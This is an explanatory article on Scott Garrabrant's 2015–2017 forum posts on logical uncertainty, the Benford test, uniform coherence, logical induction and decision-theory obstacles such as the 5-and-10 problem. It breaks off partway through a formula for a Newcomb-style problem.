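# Scott Garrabrant's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum posts and the path to Embedded Agency

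## The forum, the problem of logical uncertainty and the Benford test

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a website for mathematical research on how reasoning machines should form beliefs and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set it up, and the AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018. Between 2015 and 2017 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI and the University of California, Los Angeles, published short technical posts on it. Many are about what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement that it has not had time to prove or refute. The answers led to a theory called logical induction in 2016. The problems that theory left open led to *Embedded Agency*, a sequence that Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski in 2018.

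MIRI opened the forum to the public on 18 March 2015, after several months of private use. According to the welcome post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog Less Wrong, and MIRI wanted a place where newcomers could find and join that kind of collaboration. The forum was for work on MIRI's technical agenda, and moderators could close threads on machine learning or mathematical logic in general. The agenda's long-term aim was that machines more capable than their designers should still pursue the goals the designers intended. Logical uncertainty was one item on it, along with decision theory and several problems about agents that reason about themselves.

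Garrabrant wrote about logical uncertainty in a 14-part series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), which he described as a paper he was trying to write. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2015 and as a conference version in July 2016.

### Logical omniscience

Someone who knows how to compute π but has not computed its trillionth digit would sensibly put the chance that this digit is a 5 at one in ten. Standard probability theory does not permit that answer, because it requires probability assignments to be coherent. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, defines coherence relative to a set of axioms. Every theorem must get probability 1, and when the axioms prove that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability of "one or the other" must equal the sum of their probabilities.

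Now suppose the axioms are Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and a program runs for a billion steps, prints 5 and halts. A record of the machine's state at every step amounts to a proof in PA that the program prints 5, so the sentence "this program prints 5" is a theorem and must have probability 1. PA also proves that the program cannot print both 5 and 4, so the two probabilities must add up to at most 1, which leaves 0 for "this program prints 4". The same holds for every program that halts, however long it runs. A coherent reasoner therefore already knows the output of every such program, an assumption that philosophers call logical omniscience. It can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms don't settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), an overview of logical induction, makes the general point that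 in probability theory, a reasoner whose beliefs respect basic logical constraints cannot be uncertain about logical facts.

No program can compute a coherent probability assignment over PA, as Garrabrant and his co-authors stated in 2016. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, determined exactly how uncomputable such an assignment is. If a program could compute one, a second program could go through all sentences in order, each time keeping the sentence or its negation, whichever it found to have positive probability together with everything kept so far. The result would be a computable, complete and consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. The best that Mercier and colleagues could construct is an assignment computable in the limit, where a program prints estimates that converge on the right probability, with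 no guarantee at any finite stage of how close the current estimate is. They consider this useless to finite reasoners.

Several earlier proposals had aimed for this kind of convergence, but Garrabrant and colleagues objected that the requirement was too weak. A program can print any number for a sentence until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still converge. If the sentence is about a computation too large to run, the estimate that matters is the one the program gives without running it.

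### Harder questions for more time

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Garrabrant reviewed a few ways researchers could get around the obstacle in 2015. They could assume omniscience and study only the sentences the axioms leave undecided. They could restrict the reasoner to a finite set of sentences or rules and assume omniscience there. Or they could try to make sense of inconsistent worlds, in which some false mathematical statement holds, and spread probability over those. All of these approaches keep some omniscience. He thought this was no accident, because omniscience makes a system predictable enough to prove theorems about.

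His alternative was to let a program run forever and ask whether its probabilities eventually become good. This is trivial for any single provable or refutable sentence, because a program that searches through all proofs will eventually assign it 1 or 0. So the questions have to get harder as the program gets more time. For example, the program can be asked about an endless series of digits of π whose positions grow too fast for it to compute any of them in time. The test is whether its successive probabilities for "this digit is a 5" converge to 1/10.

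Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, take the limit over a sequence of sentences, each given one quick answer, rather than over a sequence of answers to one sentence, as earlier proposals did. Their common-sense motivation is that if a question belongs to a class that has turned out true 25% of the time, and there is no time to work it out, the answer should be near 0.25. A theory that considers only the final probability of each sentence can't account for this reasoning, because that probability is always 0 or 1.

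### The Benford test

The test case comes from Benford's law, the observation that in many collections of numbers the leading digit is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). About 30.1% of the numbers begin with 1 and about 4.6% with 9. The law provably holds for the powers of 3, and Berger and Hill (2019) explain why in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*. A number begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm lies between 0 and log10(2), and because log10(3) is irrational, the fractional parts of its multiples spread evenly between 0 and 1.

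The test uses a very sparse subset of the powers of 3. Let 3↑¹k be 3^k, let 3↑ⁿ1 be 3, and let 3↑ⁿk be 3↑ⁿ⁻¹ applied to 3↑ⁿ(k − 1). Then 3↑¹3 is 27, and 3↑²3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑³3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s, and nobody is ever likely to find out its first digit. But it is a power of 3, so the only reasonable quick estimate of the probability that it begins with a 1 is log10(2), about 0.30103. The claim that it begins with a 1 is either true or false, with nothing random about it, and the probability is a guess made without the means to compute the answer.

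To pass the Benford test, a program must take the number of a sentence in a fixed list of all sentences of set theory, run within a set time bound, and print a probability, such that its probabilities for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" converge to log10(2) as n grows. (The version Garrabrant first posted in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* used Ackermann numbers, which also grow enormously fast, but some of those are powers of 10 and begin with a 1 for certain, so he replaced them.)

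A programmer can pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the code. That would show nothing, since the number would come from the programmer's knowledge of Benford's law, and the program would fail on another family of sentences with a different frequency. The aim is a general method that passes without mentioning Benford's law. Garrabrant also distinguished a weak form of the test, in which the program may assume that only its answers on the Benford sentences count. He wrote that "passing it is not that impressive."

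### A failed attempt with simple programs

The obvious general method to try was Solomonoff induction, a 1960s scheme that predicts a sequence by mixing the predictions of all computable hypotheses. In the form Garrabrant drew on, shorter programs get more weight, and each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the data so far. The full scheme is not computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives this from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A further obstacle for the Benford test is that, with no time limit, the winning hypothesis is the slow proof search that generates the truth values, which gives correct answers far too late.

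Garrabrant therefore set a time limit. His program slowly works out the truth values of the first n sentences. To guess the truth value of sentence N, with N much larger than n, it draws random programs, favoring short ones, until one reproduces all n known values within the time limit. That program's output on sentence N is the guess. The drawn programs may use random coin flips, so the guess is "true" with some probability, and this probability should converge.

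There was a good argument that it would. Any program that gives poor probabilities on the Benford sentences can be patched to answer "true" there with probability log10(2). The patch adds a fixed number of bits. The patched program is more likely to get the Benford sentences right, and its lead grows without limit as they accumulate, so the lead must eventually outweigh the penalty for the extra bits.

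In a post of 22 July 2015, Garrabrant used a small artificial example to show where the argument fails. Let f(n) be a bit that takes 2^n steps to compute and that no faster program can distinguish from the toss of a coin that gives 1 a third of the time. The sequence E is defined by E(2k) = f(2k) and E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k), where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. A predictor has N² steps to predict E(N).

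For k = 10, the predictor has 441 steps at position 21, while computing f(21) takes about two million and f(10^10) is far out of reach. As far as the predictor can tell, each bit is 1 with probability 1/3, so the right guess for E(21) is the chance that exactly one of them is 1, which is 2 · (1/3) · (2/3) = 4/9. At position 10^10, E is f(10^10). This bit is still out of reach, so the right guess is 1/3, but the predictor now has 10^20 steps and can easily compute f(21).

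Suppose f(21) is 0. Then E(21) and E(10^10) are the same bit, and a program whose guesses at the two positions differ must be wrong at one of them. The sampling procedure throws out every program with a wrong answer. The programs that do best under it repeat their guess from position 21, so they output 1 at position 10^10 with probability 4/9. If f(21) is 1, the two bits are opposites, the best programs reverse their earlier guess, and the probability is 5/9. As k increases, the probability moves between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles at 1/3.

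The patch cannot make up for this. Suppose f(21) and f(10^10) are both 0. A program that guesses independently with the correct probabilities gets both right with probability 5/9 · 2/3 = 10/27, while a program that copies gets both right with probability 5/9, which is 1.5 times as high. When f(10^10) is 1, the factor is 3. Each new k multiplies the lead again, so after twenty of them the copying program is ahead by a factor of more than 3,000. The selection favors programs that get the whole record right, and a program can improve its whole record by tying a late answer to an uninformed early guess, even though that guess is no evidence about f(10^10). In the final post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant attributed the problem to staying consistent with a "past dumber self". He sketched a variant that combines only probabilities computed with equal resources, but did not know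 how well it would work.

Garrabrant was careful not to overstate his result. His first example, in June, used sentences of the form "this Benford number begins with a 1 if and only if that far larger one does", and a commenter doubted that it worked when such sentences are listed with all the others. A program that had access to the smaller number's first digit could correlate its guesses and still give the right probability for the Benford sentence. Garrabrant replied by restricting the list to two families of sentences, much as in the July example, and the method does fail on that list. He had no proof that it fails on the full list of sentences of set theory, but he believed that the failure extends to any procedure that scores programs by their number of correct answers and then samples them by score and simplicity.

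### Irreducible patterns

The repair starts from the fact that frequency alone does not make 0.301 the right answer. Consecutive powers of 3 obey Benford's law exactly, yet a number just after one that begins with 1 must begin with 3, 4 or 5, so its probability of a leading 1 is zero. *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (He, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2018) proves that only 6n + 3 different blocks of n leading digits ever occur in this sequence. That makes 63 blocks of ten, whereas random digits could produce about 3.5 billion. For the Benford sentences, log10(2), about 0.301, is right only if no quick program can pick out some of them on which another number would do better.

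Garrabrant and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let S be an infinite set of sentences, all provable or refutable, that a program can recognise within the time bound. Let W be any other program that works within the bound, and use it to select members of S. Write r(m, W) for the fraction of true sentences among the first m that W selects. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up to the number of sentences that W selects,

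|r(m, W) − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

The left side is the gap between the frequency in the selection and the supposed probability. On the right, 1/√m is the usual rate at which sampling error shrinks. The slowly growing √(log log m) comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the running average of endless coin tosses keeps straying from its true value. K(W) is the length of W in bits. Longer programs get more leeway because there are so many of them that some will, by luck, select stretches where even a real coin lands heads unusually often or rarely. The constant c allows for irregularities at the start. With c · K(W) equal to 10, the bound permits a gap of about 0.15 after ten thousand sentences and 0.016 after a million. If p is 0.301, a selection rule that kept finding true sentences 35% of the time would pass at ten thousand but break the pattern at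 a million.

In the preprint *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proved that if independent coin tosses decided which sentences count as true, the bound would hold for all programs W at once, with probability 1. This is because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length, but the chance that a given program exceeds the bound shrinks faster. The bound is tight: no expression that falls faster with m would hold for every coin.

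The algorithm, which Garrabrant called BenfordLearner when he posted it in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, looks for a good reference class. To judge sentence N it considers short programs X, each of which defines a class that contains N, and short programs Y, each of which cuts a subclass out of it. Among the earlier members of the overlap, it counts how many a proof search can settle in the time available (call this Q) and what fraction F of those are true. A candidate probability P then gets the penalty

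max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) )

The penalty is large if the class takes many bits to describe, or if the observed frequency is further from P than chance would explain. For each P, the algorithm finds the X that gives the smallest penalty against each Y, then records the largest of these penalties. It outputs the P for which this recorded penalty is smallest.

The proof uses the true pattern S as both the class X and the subclass Y. With S as X, the penalty for P close to p stays below a fixed limit for every subclass, because an irreducible pattern by definition has no subclass that deviates much. Every other P is penalized when S is used as Y. If p is 0.301, the candidate is 0.35, and the program for S is 20 bits long, the second term of the penalty is about 1.5 when Q is a million and about 138 when Q is ten billion, and it keeps growing. Only an X with a long description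 could compete, and that length carries its own penalty. The Solomonoff version was flawed because it rewarded agreement with earlier guesses. This algorithm doesn't, because it compares P only with observed frequencies.

By the theorem, the algorithm's output converges to the right probability on every irreducible pattern. To conclude that the algorithm passes the Benford test, one must also assume that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2), which is a conjecture. A proof looks remote, since Berger and Hill report that no theory can decide even whether the sequence 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, in which each number is one more than the square of the number before it, obeys Benford's law. Garrabrant and colleagues regard the conjecture as unimportant because any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows the law could replace 3↑ⁿ3. The example can indeed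 be changed, but a replacement would also need leading digits that no quick program can predict, which Benford's law does not guarantee.

The paper acknowledges that the algorithm has no practical use and presents it only as proof that the property is achievable. If each simulated program is allowed time T(N), the whole procedure takes on the order of T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N) steps, and the theorem doesn't specify how large N must be for the probabilities to be accurate.

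The more serious concession is that they made no attempt to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit, unlike the earlier proposals. If pairs of negation signs are repeatedly added to a provable sentence, the probabilities the algorithm assigns to the resulting sentences converge to 1. If the axioms leave the original sentence undecided, it is unclear whether the probabilities converge at all. Garrabrant and colleagues closed the preprint by asking whether one program could pass the generalised test and also converge to a coherent assignment. Garrabrant observed in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that the two demands do not conflict, because irreducible patterns contain only decidable sentences and coherent assignments can differ only on undecidable ones. But no program can sort all sentences into these two kinds, so one cannot run a separate method on each. He suggested a stronger condition,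 which he called uniform coherence, under which the probabilities respect the relations between sentences even while converging.

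## Respecting logical relations, and the step to logical induction

Garrabrant posted a definition of uniform coherence on 14 August 2015 and replaced it within ten days. The first version covered only sequences of sentences that a program could recognize quickly, and it tied the time spent on each sentence to its place in a fixed list. The new version drops both restrictions and uses two kinds of program that run forever. A sentence enumerator M writes sentences one after another, and M(t) is the latest sentence it has finished at time t. A logical predictor L prints successive lists of probabilities, and L(φ, t) is its latest probability for the sentence φ as of list t, or 1/2 if φ has not come up yet.

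The predictor is uniformly coherent if it meets three conditions:

- **Falsehood:** L(⊥, t) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a sentence that is false by definition.
- **Chains:** if M(n) provably implies M(n + 1) for every n, then L(M(t), t) converges.
- **Partitions:** if, for all large enough n, it is provable that exactly one of M₁(n), M₂(n) and M₃(n) is true, then L(M₁(t), t) + L(M₂(t), t) + L(M₃(t), t) tends to 1.

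In the last two conditions, the sentence changes with the time available, so the predictor cannot just wait for each proof.

An example is an endless list of programs, each of which provably halts and prints one whole number, with running times that grow too fast for the predictor to keep up. One enumerator writes "program n prints an odd number", another writes "program n prints an even number", and a third always writes ⊥. For each n, PA proves that exactly one of the three is true, though the proof may be too long to write out in time. The condition requires only that the three probabilities sum to 1 in the limit. The predictor may therefore give 0.7 to "odd" and 0.6 to "even" for program 10, but it can't keep producing sums of 1.3 forever. The condition doesn't restrict how the predictor divides the total between "odd" and "even", so 0.5 and 0.5 would satisfy it, and so would 0.01 and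 0.99, even if nine in ten of the programs print odd numbers.

The chain condition is less obviously desirable. Applied to an enumerator that keeps writing the same sentence, it makes the predictor settle on a probability for that sentence. It also constrains the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive sentences, such as "the shortest proof of C has exactly n symbols" for each n, where C is some conjecture. The sentence "C has a proof of at most n symbols" implies the same sentence for n + 1, so its probability converges to some p as n grows, and the probability of its negation converges to 1 − p. For each n, exactly one of these holds: C has a proof of at most n − 1 symbols, its shortest proof has exactly n, or it has no proof of at most n. The three probabilities must sum to 1 in the limit, and the first and third tend to p and 1 − p, so the probability of "exactly n" tends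 to 0.

### What the condition leaves open

Garrabrant's own example was the sequence "PA has no contradiction with a proof shorter than n". If PA is consistent, each of these sentences is provable by going through all the shorter strings of symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and n = 100, that means about 10^168 strings. A predictor that is merely coherent in the limit may wait for each search to finish, so the newest sentence might never get a high probability. A uniformly coherent predictor must give the newest sentence a probability that tends to 1. (Put ⊥ in the other two places of the partition condition.)

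A commenter objected that this would force the predictor to be certain of every true sentence, which is impossible. Garrabrant replied that it would not. If φ(n) is true and provable for every n, the probability of φ(n) goes to 1 as n grows, but the probability of "φ(n) for all n" may stay well below 1. The commenter withdrew the objection. In the example, the predictor may forever keep assigning probability 0.7 to "PA has no contradiction", which PA cannot prove.

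Many inductive logics rule out such a gap with Gaifman's condition, which sets the probability of a statement about all numbers equal to the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. A reasoner that met this condition and was certain of the theorems of PA would be certain of every truth of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment of probabilities, so no program could even converge on one. A computable reasoner that is certain of the theorems of PA therefore cannot avoid such gaps.

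### Drawing programs at random

Garrabrant did not know at first whether any program could be uniformly coherent. The answer came from modifying a method Demski proposed in 2012, which draws logical sentences at random and keeps those that are consistent with the ones already kept. Garrabrant recounts that he, Demski and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI changed the method in 2014 to draw programs instead.

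The modified Demski prior starts from a set of axioms. It draws a random program, with short ones more likely, and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. It keeps the list if the whole list is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discards it. It repeats this forever, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that the sentence is ever kept. No program can decide consistency in general, so the computable version works in stages. At stage t it draws 2^t programs, runs each for 2^t steps, and rejects a list only if a limited search finds a contradiction.

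The proof that this works dates from 23 August 2015, and Garrabrant credits it mainly to Fallenstein. Suppose a program T writes, for every n, the sentence "exactly one of M₁(n), M₂(n) and M₃(n) is true", and all of these sentences are provable. At a late enough stage, T is almost sure to be among the programs drawn, and the procedure can reject it only if it conflicts with earlier lists. But T writes only theorems, so any lists that conflict with it also conflict with the axioms. Since only finitely many programs come before T, the search finds all such conflicts from some stage on. After that, the procedure accepts T's entire output, including sentences whose proofs are far out of reach.

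The individual sentences must also be drawn. A program that writes only M₁(t) needs a fixed number of bits plus about 2 · log2(t) bits to specify t. For t = 100, the extra bits lower the program's probability by a factor of about 10,000, but stage 100 makes about 10^30 draws. So M₁(t), M₂(t), M₃(t) and their negations almost certainly all come up. The search detects simple propositional contradictions, so it keeps exactly one sentence from each pair of a sentence and its negation. Together with the sentence from T, this means that exactly one of the three is accepted in nearly every run, so the sum of their probabilities must tend to 1.

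In a complete theory, a chain of sentences in which each implies the next either becomes true at some point and stays true, or is false throughout, an event called E∞. The chance that the procedure accepts the current sentence tends to 1 if the chain becomes true and to 0 under E∞. So if E∞ has probability 0.3, the predictor's probabilities converge to 0.7. The original post swaps the two limits, but its final value, the probability that E∞ does not happen, is right.

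A procedure that draws single sentences can fail to accept "every sentence that T writes is true", even when everything T writes is a theorem. *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains that the original procedure might first draw "T writes at least one false sentence", which would permanently rule out the general claim. That sentence can be consistent with the axioms because they also have nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. A program's list is harder to block, because the procedure rejects it only if particular sentences on it cause a conflict. Even after accepting "T writes a false sentence", the procedure can still accept all of T's actual output. The resulting theory puts the false sentence at a nonstandard step that no real run ever reaches.

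### Two papers that did not fit together

*Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), soon renamed *Inductive Coherence*, restated the definition for sequences that a program can write in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed for the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It also proved that the partition condition extends to any fixed number of alternatives. The probabilities that a far-off digit of π is 0, 1, 2, ..., 9 must therefore tend to sum to 1. But there was no reason to expect each probability to be near 1/10, because the method respects logical relations without learning frequencies. Learning frequencies was the strength of the algorithm built for the Benford test.

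A companion paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, returned to frequencies. Its predictor uses the results of small computations to forecast those of large ones, which may arrive after delays of any length. These delays cause a problem similar to the one in the Solomonoff approach. Suppose a single toss of a fair coin decides the outcomes of a million consecutive forecasts, and the predictor gets the results only after making all of them. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads makes no errors, while one that sensibly assigns a probability of 1/2 has a squared error of 0.25 each time, or 250,000 in total. If the next toss decides an even longer run of forecasts and lands tails, a forecaster that always predicts tails may move far ahead. A method that follows the forecaster with the best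 record will switch back and forth between these two and never settle on 1/2.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, compares forecasters only on sparse sets of independent forecasts, so each toss in effect counts once. Counted this way, "always heads" has an average squared error of 0.5, and the sensible forecaster has 0.25. EvOp converges on the best possible predictions if one of its forecasters makes them.

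In its April 2016 announcement, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, MIRI called the papers' results perhaps its most significant of the past year. MIRI could get either property separately but did not know how to get both from one algorithm. The methods had little in common. One builds random theories and never checks a guess against an outcome, while the other uses a record of outcomes and does not take logic into account.

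Outside experts were less impressed. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), compiled while it was deciding on a grant to MIRI, covers both papers. One reviewer noted that the algorithm for inductive coherence takes double-exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^n), which for n = 10 is a 309-digit number. The same reviewer asked how someone who has to stop early could be sure that the current probability is anywhere near its final value, and suspected that no program can decide this. An internal reviewer added that inductive coherence allows a system to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself later. Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier constructions do not.

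Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He wrote that existing theories of ideal induction are uncomputable, so "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", which is progress. He accepted that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave one. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, and Demski's original prior treats them as independent. If each had probability 0.9, the probability that the first hundred were all true would be about 0.00003, and the probability that every axiom was true would be 0, so the prior cannot be used to reason from PA at all. The modified prior avoids this because one short program can write all the axioms at once.

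That is an advantage over the older prior, but it does not answer the question about stopping early. Soares replied to the internal reviewer that the work aimed to use simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. His reply explains why MIRI did the work but does not answer the objection.

The companion paper also had gaps in its proof of a key lemma. A reviewer pointed out that the proof applied an inequality for fixed quantities to a random one and assumed without proof that a certain sequence was a Markov chain. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor supplied clarifications, which MIRI added to the paper. The same reviewer asked why the paper had not used a standard method that weights forecasters by their past performance. Soares answered that this method fails on the paper's coin example, which was designed to make it fail.

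Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. Before the reviews came in, he had put the chance of a "meh" from outside reviewers at 60% for the paper on coherence. The papers interested him because the simple ways of achieving the two properties seemed incompatible.

### Prices and traders

By September 2016, when Soares published his replies, the attempt to reconcile the two had produced a new theory. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price on day n is $0.60, anyone may buy or sell shares at that price that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n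 characters.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. To value its holdings, consider all the "worlds" that are still possible, meaning all ways of calling sentences true or false that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the theorems published so far. If T₁, …, Tₙ are the trades up to day n, including the cash paid or received, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is what they are worth in world W, the trader exploits the market when the set

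{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W still possible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. It risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. The idea descends from the classical "Dutch book" argument that a rational person's beliefs should never permit a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Logical induction asks only for protection against betting strategies that a program can find efficiently.

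Two trades show how this one requirement yields both properties. Suppose the market keeps pricing "program n prints an odd number" and "program n prints an even number" at $0.60 each. A trader sells one share of each and takes in $1.20. It will have to pay out exactly $1 whichever is true, so it makes 20 cents without knowing what the program prints. Until the deductive process rules out both being true, the trader loses 80 cents per pair in the worst possible world, so it must limit how many pairs it has open. If it limits its possible losses to $80, it can have a hundred pairs open at a time. It can sell new pairs as old ones settle, so its profits grow without limit if the mispricing never stops.

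Suppose the market prices the Benford sentences, "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", at 0.50. A trader that sells one share of each collects 50 cents per share and owes $1 if the sentence is true. If about 30.1% of the sentences are true, then over a thousand settled sales the trader collects $500 and pays out about $301, an average gain of about 20 cents per sale. To stop this, the price has to move toward 0.301. As with irreducible patterns, the theorem on such sequences requires them to look random to any efficient method.

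Neither property needs a separate mechanism, because a trader can use any exploitable pattern that a program can find in polynomial time. The criterion also covers sentences that the axioms never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, although neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved. Similar arguments show that prices converge and that their limits form a coherent probability assignment. If prices did not converge, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

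### Finding the prices

The market has to resist exploitation by every efficient trader, even though the traders react to its prices. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price today is below 0.50. A trader that buys at any price below 0.50 and sells at 0.50 or above profits at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this trader by requiring strategies to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price changes the order only slightly. A permitted trader might order 10 · (0.5 − p) shares at price p. It buys one share at 0.40, sells one at 0.60 and does nothing at 0.50, so the algorithm can set the price at 0.50.

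This is a fixed point, because the orders placed at these prices give no reason to change them. The algorithm finds one for many traders at once. Each day it considers more traders from a list of all efficient traders and combines their strategies into a single "supertrader". Each strategy is a rule that states an order for every possible set of prices, so the algorithm can work out the supertrader's reaction before announcing any prices. It then looks for prices at which the supertrader has nothing worth buying or selling. If a trader wants to buy a sentence at any price below $1, the price goes to $1, where a share can never return more than it cost.

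In practice, the result is little more than a proof that such a reasoner can exist. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits. A market could price "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 for a million days, lose about $500,000 to a trader that buys one share a day, and still be a logical inductor if it corrected the price afterwards. The reviewer's question about stopping early therefore applies to logical induction as well. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say that its convergence bounds are poor, that it wastes resources, and that it does not select what to reason about. Limiting traders to polynomial time is a choice of convenience. Admitting only traders that run in n² steps would give a faster inductor that misses more patterns.

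Ten years later the criterion is still a reference point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It takes a finite set of propositions with known logical relations, treats the model's probabilities as prices, and measures incoherence by the largest profit that a portfolio of total size 1 can guarantee. If "odd" and "even" are priced at 0.60 each, the best portfolio sells half a share of each and guarantees 10 cents. This gives a definite number at a finite time, which logical induction does not. But because the measure counts only guaranteed profits, it misses wrong frequencies. A Benford sentence priced at 0.50 scores zero if the known relations leave its truth open.

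## Choosing actions with a logical inductor: two obstacles

A logical inductor sets prices on sentences but takes no actions. The simplest way to build an agent around one is to have the inductor price sentences about what the agent will do and what utility will result, and have the agent take the action with the highest expected utility. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, posted on 17 April, Garrabrant (2017) described two ways this goes wrong. He used logical inductors to make the problems concrete but believed that both are more general.

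### A false belief that costs nothing

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent can take 5 or 10, and more is better. Let Pₙ be the inductor's prices on day n and Eₙ the expected values that follow from them. The agent faces the choice anew every day. If it takes the amount Aₙ, its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, and its rule is

Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), otherwise Aₙ = 10

Taking 5 gives 0.5 and taking 10 gives 1, so the agent should settle on 10, but with some logical inductors it settles on 5.

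Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and 0 if the agent takes 10, and it has enough money to keep the market's expectations at those values. The agent therefore takes 5. The trader's bets about 5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them. Its bets about 10 applied only if the agent took 10, so they are cancelled. The trader still has all its money the next day and can repeat this forever.

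The bets lapse because of how traders build them from ordinary shares. To bet against "utility is 1" if the agent takes 10, at a price of 0.20, a trader sells one share of "the agent takes 10 and utility is 1" and buys 0.20 shares of "the agent takes 10". If the market's conditional probability is also 0.20, the sale pays for the purchase. If the agent then takes 5, both sentences are false, all the shares are worthless, and the trader is back where it started. A better-informed trader who correctly bets that taking 10 would bring a utility of 1 also earns nothing, so nobody exploits the market, and it still counts as a logical inductor.

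A commenter asked whether such a rich trader was representative of the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on the forum, replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to reason about worst cases. He expected these cases to correspond to real problems, but called the question difficult. In this example, a designer could avoid the failure by giving the money to a different trader, but only if the designer already knows which trader is right about 10, because the agent's own experience will never show which one is.

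### Exploration and surprise

One attempted repair is epsilon exploration, which makes the agent take each action with a small probability ε. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes 5 if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, takes 10 if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, and otherwise makes the comparison.

Let ε be 0.01. If the price of "the agent takes 10" falls below one cent, the agent takes 10, and anyone who bought at that price receives a dollar. The price therefore can't stay below a cent, and even an agent that prefers 5 takes 10 on about one day in a hundred, on days the market can't predict. The rich trader loses money on its false bets on those days and eventually runs out. The agent learns that 10 is better and takes 5 on only about one day in a hundred. The commenter had suggested a milder fix, adding traders who would keep the *price* of each action above ε. Eisenstat answered that this would not be enough, because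 the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes 10.

Exploration is dangerous when a single mistake can be fatal. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.01 at each decision has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand decisions. Garrabrant considered a different defect more serious. An agent can now take 10 either because it expects 10 to be better or because the exploration clause tells it to. The consequences of taking 10 may differ between these two cases, especially if someone is predicting the agent.

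The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to whatever is there, but players who take one box usually leave with the million. Garrabrant's version makes the agent's own market the predictor:

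Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

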